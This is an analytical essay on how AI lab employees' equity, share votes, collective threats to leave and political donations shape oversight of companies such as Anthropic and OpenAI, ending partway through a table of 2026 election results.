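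The protection has also been weaker in practice than in law. Gitau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley ended in dismissal, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress closed that loophole in 2010.

A listing also reduces the company's power over former staff. Once the lock-up ends, they can generally sell their vested shares through a broker, whatever they have said about the company.

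### People who spoke out in 2025 and 2026

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in late 2024, said in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. That October he criticised the company's safety claims in *The New York Times*. OpenAI's old exit agreement would have made this very risky. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril". He said he had seen how hard it was for people to act on their values, and he planned to study poetry. Anthropic's tender offer that month was open to former employees, so he may still have been able to sell vested shares after leaving.

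Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same month and wrote in *The New York Times* that putting adverts in ChatGPT could lead the company to exploit what users confide in it, but OpenAI went ahead with the adverts. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, left in March over its agreement with the US military, saying that surveillance and autonomous weapons deserved more deliberation. OpenAI kept the contract. All four gave up a senior or well-paid job and whatever equity had not vested, but none is known to have said how much that was worth.

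Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had a much larger audience. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon left about ten weeks before the listing, which went ahead despite his warning. When he left, Nolan reported, the company's valuation was expected to approach $2 trillion. Coxon's equity is not public, but he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so on a four-year schedule at least a quarter of his first Anthropic grant had not vested.

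Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon without resigning, added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in his own public response that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff generally own more shares, so if Marks is right, wealth has not made them complacent. But many of them joined when Anthropic was small because they were already worried about AI, and they might be even more worried without the shares.

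These were warnings about AI in general, or objections to decisions that were already public. Anthropic's leaders say that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who says the same takes little risk. Reporting that a particular model had failed a test the week before its release would be much riskier, and more useful to a regulator.

Objecting inside the company can also end badly. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues who fear retaliation may become more cautious either way.

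### Rich enough to leave

Shares that an employee can sell should make it easier to resign. But on the day Anthropic listed, many staff had less money to spend than headlines suggested. For example, if an employee had $10 million in equity, half of it vested, and could sell 10% of the vested half, she would raise $500,000, or about $250,000 after tax. That is less than Kokotajlo's family would have had left after losing his equity, though she may also have savings from her salary or an earlier tender offer.

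Once she can sell the rest of her vested shares, she will have about $2.5 million after tax, enough to live on for years without a job. But if she resigned, she would still lose unvested shares worth $5 million before tax. That can give her a reason to delay, since the loss shrinks as more of her shares vest. It may not shrink if the company gives her new grants, as technology companies often do every year.

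The timing of resignations could therefore be misleading. Suppose warnings become more common in 2027, when Anthropic's staff can sell more of their shares. This could mean that money had freed people to speak, that it had kept them quiet until then, or both. A warning delayed by a year may come too late to affect the model it concerns.

Resignations also don't show how many people said nothing. One public resignation from a staff of 5,300 is what one would expect if ten people shared Coxon's view and one in ten acted on it, or if 1,000 shared it and one in 1,000 acted. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left in the months up to August 2024. Few explained why in public. Some may have signed agreements restricting what they could say, while others may have found a better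 job or had no complaint.

Figures on the concerns that staff raise internally, and on how the company responds, would reveal more than the number of people who quit. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports lab insiders, tracks six labs and found that none publishes such figures, according to its *AI Companies*.

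## How much say do staff have over what their company does?

Raising a concern only helps if someone with power acts on it. Staff could hold some of that power themselves, through votes attached to their shares or through the damage they could do by leaving together. They have very few votes, but when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, the board gave in within two days, even though it was legally free to ignore them.

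### Anthropic's five classes of share

In most companies a share carries both a claim on profits and a vote. Anthropic separates the two, using five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
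| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |

The general vote covers whatever Anthropic puts to all its stockholders, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders hold their Class F share through Founder LLC, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use it. The founders' control ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

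Staff who own Class A shares therefore can't win a general vote against the founders. If they owned a quarter of all Class A shares, they would cast

0.25 × 49.9% ≈ 12.5%

of the general vote. Their votes count for more when the founders disagree among themselves. If most of the founders can't settle on a position, the LLC has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders split theirs. A quarter of the Class A shares would then be worth a quarter of the whole vote.

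Anthropic's listing gave its richer employees a new legal way to challenge the company on behalf of the public. Under Delaware law, stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, but only if they own enough stock. In a private company they need 2% of the shares, which would have been worth over $20 billion at Anthropic's offer price. In a listed company $2 million of stock is enough, and many Anthropic employees will own that much outright once their awards vest. Employees who sued would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

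### Can founders and staff overrule the trust?

The trust could at first choose one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now chooses four of seven, although one of the four seats needs additional approval, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees appoint their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

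Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. It would mostly have to do this through the directors it picks. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

Shortly before the listing, the trust did not even have a majority on the board. The LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one empty seat that the trust had not filled since May. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly over whether to delay a model. Daniela Amodei, another founder, sits on the board's nominating committee,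 according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and the trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee.

The staff's Class E shares matter most in a conflict between the founders and the trust. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the new class would give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes these as votes on "specified protections". Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On this reading, the staff vote protects the trust from the founders, who would need the employees' support to overrule it.

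That role seems to be new. According to loops, the charter in force just before the listing gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, though the unpublished trust agreement presumably did. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* explains that an older charter had two routes to changing the trust's powers, one of which required approval from the holders of 85% of the voting shares.

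The protection is stronger when the founders need a larger staff majority. If each of 5,300 employees had one vote, the founders would need 2,651 votes for a simple majority. Under an 85% rule, 796 employees could block them.

Suppose the trust's directors want to hold back a profitable model and the founders want to release it. The trustees have no financial stake in the outcome, but most of the staff have a large one. Staff would also be voting on a dispute involving the people who run the company and can dismiss them. But staff who distrusted the founders' reasons could refuse to help them, which outside shareholders can't do.

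### Votes at OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's staff have no comparable vote. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns only 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Staff and outside investors own shares but can't use them to choose the board.

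Former staff did try to influence that restructuring. OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control. In April 2025, a group of 12 former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing the plan, and OpenAI dropped the plan the next month. The company credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so it is hard to say how much the former employees contributed.

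Under the final agreement with California, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals but worries that directors who sit on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

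At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Google DeepMind belongs entirely to Google's parent, Alphabet, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which carry no votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Anthropic's staff therefore have more formal power than their counterparts elsewhere, who have little.

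### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of informal power in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to voice when they think exit will follow. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, leaving nobody to complain. Loyalty helps by keeping these people long enough to be heard.

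Staff at Californian labs can join a rival at once, so their complaints carry an obvious threat to leave. Departures also remove critics from a lab, as clearly happened when OpenAI's long-term risk researchers left in 2024. A safety researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may do better work there, but she can no longer raise objections inside OpenAI.

Hirschman also discussed boycotts, in which people threaten to leave but promise to stay or return if the organisation changes. OpenAI's staff did something very similar.

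### November 2023 at OpenAI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members fired Altman as chief executive. They wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. The board belonged to a nonprofit, and its legal duty was to OpenAI's mission. Neither staff nor investors could vote to overrule it.

Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, quit the same day, and three senior researchers followed. Executives and investors pressed all weekend for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit.

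On Monday morning OpenAI's staff published a letter telling the board to reinstate Altman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 500 people signed at first, and 738 of roughly 770 had signed by that evening. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would come back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

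The threat was credible because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so staff who moved there could have continued much of the same work. The board would have lost nearly everyone who knew how to run the company.

Money is the obvious explanation for why so many people signed. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the figure from earlier that year. Equity worth $1 million at the new price would have been worth around $340,000 at the old one, and perhaps nothing if OpenAI collapsed. Business Insider later reported that long-serving staff, who had the most equity and influence, had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues on Sunday night to collect signatures. It also reported that hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft.

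The pending sale can't explain most of the signatures, though. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 had joined since. On a normal vesting schedule, those people had nothing to sell yet. Only 32 employees did not sign, so at least 363 of the 395 newcomers (92%) did. They did have unvested equity, which would also have lost most of its value if the company had collapsed. This is evidence against the sale as the main motive, but not against financial motives in general.

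A single signature among 700 also does very little to save anyone's equity. But once most colleagues have signed, adding a name has almost no downside and leaving it off is conspicuous, so peer pressure is a good explanation for the last couple of hundred signatures. Loyalty to Altman or a large shareholding better explains why some people wrote the letter and made the calls.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave a similar account on a podcast in 2024. She said staff believed the only options were Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company, and that some feared he would retaliate against anyone who opposed him. Toner was on the losing side of the dispute, so she is not a neutral source. But staff also had good reason to distrust the board, which had put their jobs at risk and would not explain why. In the letter, staff claimed that directors had told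 OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

Sutskever testified in 2025 that he hadn't expected staff to feel strongly either way. The board misread its employees so badly that it could have lost them even if none of them had owned shares. Loyalty, distrust, peer pressure and money all pushed people to sign, and the letter alone can't show how much each mattered.

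### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until a Friday to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose or lose a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

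Anthropic's leaders were resisting the government, not their own employees, so pressure from staff at its rivals is more revealing. By the day of the deadline, more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The signatories argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. After Anthropic sued in March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed in their personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic.

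OpenAI changed its agreement within days. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Staff were not the only source of pressure, because many customers were deleting ChatGPT in protest. Google's employees had less success. In April hundreds of them asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, and Google reportedly signed an agreement for such work within days.

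The courts mostly sided with Anthropic. In March a federal judge in California suspended the government's measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) still described the dispute as unresolved in June. On August 27 the California court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to a timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling protects a company that refuses the government, but it doesn't give engineers a right to refuse their employer.

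### When staff pressure works

These disputes belong to a longer series, which began before the current labs were rich.

| Dispute | Share of staff who took part | Threat to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: AI for military drone footage | About 5% | About a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI, 2023: Altman's dismissal | About 96% | Jobs waiting at Microsoft | The board gave in |
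| Google, 2024: cloud contract with Israel | Well under 1% joined sit-ins | Little | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract |
| OpenAI, 2026: Pentagon agreement | About 2% signed the open letter | A few resignations | OpenAI changed the wording |
| Google, 2026: classified military work | Under 1% | Little | Google went ahead |

A rough rule fits most of the table. Managers should give in when

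C < p × L

where C is the cost of conceding, p is the chance that staff carry out their threat and L is the loss if they do. Scarce skills raise L, because the company can't replace the people who go. Unity raises L too, since more of them go at once. A rival that is ready to hire raises p. In November 2023 all three were about as high as they could be, and L was close to the whole value of OpenAI.

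The 2018 dispute shows that C matters as well. Only 5% of Google's staff signed that year's letter, but the drone contract was reportedly worth as little as $9 million at the start, and Google's annual revenue was above $100 billion. The Israeli contract, which Google shared with Amazon, was worth $1.2 billion. A safety delay at Anthropic could cost far more than that, so a few hundred signatures probably wouldn't be enough to get one.

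Another company may also do the work anyway. Palantir took on much of the drone project after Google left it, and OpenAI was ready to do the work when Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Staff who wrote to their leaders in 2026 understood this, so they tried to organise across companies. In 2025, Google also abandoned its pledge not to build AI for weapons, seven years after the staff protest that led to the pledge.

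### Staff against the overseers

The rule applies whether or not the staff are right. In 2023 the directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive they no longer trusted, and the staff made that power useless. Stokel-Walker notes that an outside review found the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about AI safety, so the episode is a poor example of employees choosing profit over safety. But the result was still bad for oversight, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what its chief executive tells it.

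The same thing could happen at Anthropic if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, although the staff's wealth would change the threat. Microsoft could promise to take all of OpenAI's people in 2023 because there were only 770 of them. A rival that offered to replace the unvested stock units of Anthropic's staff would have needed $85 billion at the offer price. Few companies could pay that, which makes a mass move less likely. But employees who already have $10 million in shares they can sell don't need a rival, and could stop working until the board gave in.

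Staff power can also make oversight stronger. If a chief executive ignored an order from the board to halt a release, the board would need engineers who were willing to obey it instead. OpenAI's safety committee has the legal right to stop a model, but its power depends partly on whether the people who run the servers would take its side. In 2023, the board had given them no reason to side with it.

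### If AI does the research

All of this informal power depends on the labs needing their staff, and the labs are trying to reduce that need by automating their work. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs.

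The simplest estimate of the effect is discouraging for staff. If a fraction s of them walk out, and AI does a share a of the work without their help, the lab loses

s × (1 − a)

of its output. With no automation, OpenAI's 96% would have stopped 96% of the work. If AI did 80% of the work, the same walkout would stop only 19%, and a board or a chief executive could wait for the strikers to come back.

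That estimate assumes the tasks are independent, but research tasks mostly aren't. Someone has to choose which experiments get scarce computing power, notice when a result is wrong and decide whether a model is fit to release. If all other work waits for those decisions, the few people who make them can stop the whole lab, and they become harder to replace as the machines around them get faster.

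Hiring so far fits this second picture better. Anthropic kept hiring quickly and spending more on stock pay while its models took over much of the coding. In an internal survey that Anthropic published in December 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude for about 60% of their work, but most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it. Models have improved a lot since then, so the share they could hand over is probably higher now. Hiring is also evidence of how useful staff are in normal times, not of whether a lab could survive three months without them.

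Even if staff as a whole remain essential, power may move from the thousands who build products to a few dozen people who direct the AI systems and control the computers. A few dozen people can agree on a demand much more easily than 5,300 can, but they are also easier for a founder to choose, watch and keep happy. A chief executive who wanted to do something most employees opposed would need far fewer people to cooperate.

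Votes don't weaken in this way, because they don't depend on whether the company needs the voter's work. If automation made the threat to leave much less powerful, Anthropic's founders would still have their 50.1% and its trust would still choose most of the board. Staff would have their Class E shares for as long as they were employed.

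## What do lab staff and founders buy with political money?

Staff who can't change what their company does can still try to change the laws it has to follow. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in the 2026 US congressional elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Most of the money that public filings trace to individuals came from a few founders and investors. Ordinary staff gave a few million dollars, much of it to help one Manhattan candidate who lost.

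### Who may give what

| Route | Who may use it | Limit | Public record of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to a candidate | Individuals, but not companies | $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election | Yes, once a donor's total passes $200 |
| Company PAC | Mostly the company's own staff | $5,000 a year from each person | Yes, above the same threshold |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies and nonprofits | None | Yes, but the donor may be a nonprofit |
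| Political nonprofit | Individuals and companies | None | No |

A direct contribution usually helps a candidate more than the same sum given to a super PAC. The campaign decides how to spend it, and federal law lets candidates buy broadcast adverts at a station's lowest rate shortly before an election, while super PACs pay the market price. But direct contributions are capped, so an engineer with $10 million and a founder with $25 billion can each give a candidate at most $7,000. Giving a large sum this way takes many like-minded colleagues, whereas the other routes favour donors with a lot of money.

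Federal law bars people who are not citizens or permanent residents from giving to candidates or PACs. This excludes lab employees on temporary visas and most of DeepMind's staff in London. Enforcement of all these rules is weak. Four of the six seats on the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees them, were vacant in October, according to *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026).

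Anthropic set up a company PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Transformer reported that staff had contributed $119,019 by May. At that point the PAC had not chosen any candidates, though observers expected it to support both parties. The company can't add its own money to what the PAC gives. OpenAI has no such PAC.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Most AI election money went through two networks of super PACs. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker run by the researcher Molly White, reports that the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Four people gave 93% of the money raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's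 president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

Leading the Future has announced much larger sums. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, counting nonprofits, according to NOTUS, and more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its filings for 2025 showed $50.8 million, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported. Nonprofits don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't check the rest. Some of the network's spending is also hard to trace. An analysis by The Intercept found that it had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

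Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by October 22, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, so its final total is probably a little higher. Its super PACs belong to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which said it had raised $80 million by the end of June.

| Source of money | Leading the Future | Public First |
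|---|---|---|
| AI labs | None, according to OpenAI and the network | $20 million from Anthropic to the nonprofit |
| Lab founders | $25 million from the Brockmans | $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Investors | $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz | None among the main named donors |
| Lab staff | None among the main named donors | $2.15 million from five people at Anthropic, $250,000 from Google DeepMind |

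Anthropic said it made the gift because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Anthropic allows the nonprofit to use the $20 million only to educate the public about AI policy, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) confirms that the money may not go towards elections.

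The condition probably has little effect on how much the network can spend on candidates. If Public First Action was going to spend $20 million on public education anyway, Anthropic's gift pays for that and frees $20 million of other donors' money for elections. By its own figures, the nonprofit had about $60 million from other donors, more than twice what the network had spent on candidates by late October. The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The condition would reduce election spending only if the nonprofit wanted to spend more than that $60 million on elections.

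OpenAI's position is the reverse of Anthropic's, since the company gives nothing while its president, Greg Brockman, gives a great deal. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo on June 1, OpenAI said it had not donated to any super PAC. Staff had pressed its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, at a tense meeting in May. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Lehane had advised on setting up the Leading the Future network, and that the director of its affiliated nonprofit had described OpenAI as one of four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny this. The director may have been counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's, a natural mistake that would also show how little some people in the business distinguish between the two.

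The two networks disagree less about policy than their adverts suggest. Both say they support some safeguards, including protections for children online. Leading the Future says it wants federal rules, and Public First's co-leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that he would accept a federal law that overrode state laws if it was comprehensive. In practice, they disagree about what should happen until such a law passes. Congress had not passed one, so overriding state laws without a strong replacement would remove most of the rules that apply specifically to frontier labs.

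### What staff gave

Transformer searched FEC filings for donors who named a lab as their employer. By the end of March 2026, it had found 302 donations from Anthropic staff, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI staff, worth more than $300,000. The filings contain some mistakes. For example, one person listed under OpenAI had left for Anthropic in 2024. The count also misses people who gave a candidate less than $200.

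Even at Anthropic, only roughly 70 staff donated, which is between 1% and 3% of the workforce, depending on whether one uses the headcount from before or after the year's hiring. The three largest donors together gave about $285,000, almost a third of the total, while the median donor gave $6,500. About a third of the money went to two candidates: Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists 56 gifts to Bores from Anthropic staff worth $186,000, or about $3,300 each, so most of these donors gave the maximum or close to it.

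In June some staff turned to super PACs. Between June 8 and June 22, five Anthropic employees gave Public First $2.15 million, more than twice what Transformer had counted from all the company's staff by March. Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000 and Jan Leike $400,000. The super PAC that received the money passed nearly everything it raised that quarter to the affiliate supporting Bores, whose primary was on June 23, so most of the staff money probably went to his race.

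OpenAI's biggest staff donors supported the same side, against their own president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that these donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Brockman's.

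One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of the $215,000, so the revolt is smaller than the headlines imply. He gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores and $28,000 directly to three candidates. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted if it didn't lead to binding rules. Colleagues who agree with Brockman have little reason to add $3,500 to his $25 million, so the list of donors reveals little about what OpenAI's staff think in general. The donations are still good evidence that some employees will pay to oppose their own president in public, and that OpenAI has not stopped them.

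### What founders gave elsewhere

Lab founders also spent money on politics that had little to do with AI rules. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October, Shultz reports. That is about three and a half times what all the AI super PACs spent. Musk also owns rocket, car and social network businesses, so nobody can say how much of his spending concerned AI. The Brockmans gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to the Californian broadcaster KION, on top of what they gave Leading the Future.

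Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown has handled much of the company's contact with the White House. In April 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, his wife, Michelle Valentine, made more than half a dozen maximum donations to Republicans. The few earlier donations by Brown that Shultz could find went to Democrats. Shultz calls the change a "conveniently timed rebrand". The couple may have sincerely changed their minds, but the timing fits an attempt to be heard by the party in power.

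Political donations seem to buy access to officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman describe an experiment in which an activist group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group revealed that the attendees were donors. The experiment did not test whether the donors got the policy they wanted.

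### The fight over Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to keep Bores out of Congress. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, a Manhattan seat so safe for Democrats that the primary effectively decides the election. The network's adverts attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, although CNBC lists Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the network's donors.

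Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Press reports give two figures for the AI money in the race, and both are right. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $27 million from all the AI super PACs, while Sledge counted $21.3 million from only the two big networks.

| Spender | Position on Bores | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against | $8.2 million |
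| Public First | For | $13.2 million |
| Other groups, including Dream NYC and You Can Push Back | For | About $5.8 million |
| Total | | About $27 million |

The two networks' amounts total $21.4 million, which matches Sledge's figure apart from rounding. The other groups' share is the rest of the roughly $19 million that Rogelberg reports for Bores's side. Counts of Public First's spending range from about $12 million just after the primary to Stan's figure of about $15 million. Rogelberg's headline is wrong about who paid. None of the money is known to have come from OpenAI or Anthropic as companies. It came from founders, investors, staff, the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and people whom Public First Action doesn't name.

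Leading the Future got the result it had promised, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He also supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores doesn't. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired to lead its work on long-term strategy, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

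AI money probably did not decide the race. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him and still lost. His supporters say the attacks made him better known and attracted donors. If so, the $8.2 million spent against him may have lost him few votes or none, but there is no way to know how he would have done without it.

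The main purpose of the spending may have been to frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to warn politicians that the industry will target them if they propose AI rules without involving it. At $8.2 million each, Leading the Future raised enough for about ten such campaigns, and Congress has 535 members, so the threat works only if many of them think they could be among the ten. After the primary, a person familiar with the network's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale. Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because future sponsors of AI laws now know that someone will pay to defend them, though Kovacevich called this spin.

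### November

Both networks had high success rates by early July. Of Leading the Future's 28 candidates, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, while Public First's only loss was Bores. But these rates give a safe incumbent who received a little help the same weight as a candidate in a close race that cost millions. Public First's record looks much worse when weighted by money, since 56% of its spending went to Bores.

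Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC network for the cryptocurrency industry, and shares a strategist with it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake's 91% success rate came mostly from races in which its candidate was the favourite. Its side won all 74 of those races but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

In the general election on November 3, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan. People who follow campaign finance told Sledge that the networks had realised how much the public disliked data centres and feared for jobs. The networks may also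 have doubted that general election spending changes votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that contact and advertising usually have no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections, though they can in primaries. A network that believed this would spend early, in the primaries, and then use what was left to build goodwill with likely winners.

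Nine close races that attracted AI money had clear results by the morning of November 4. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that belongs to neither network, spent in four of them. The nine races went as follows, according to Citation Needed and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
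| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Marshall lost |
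| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
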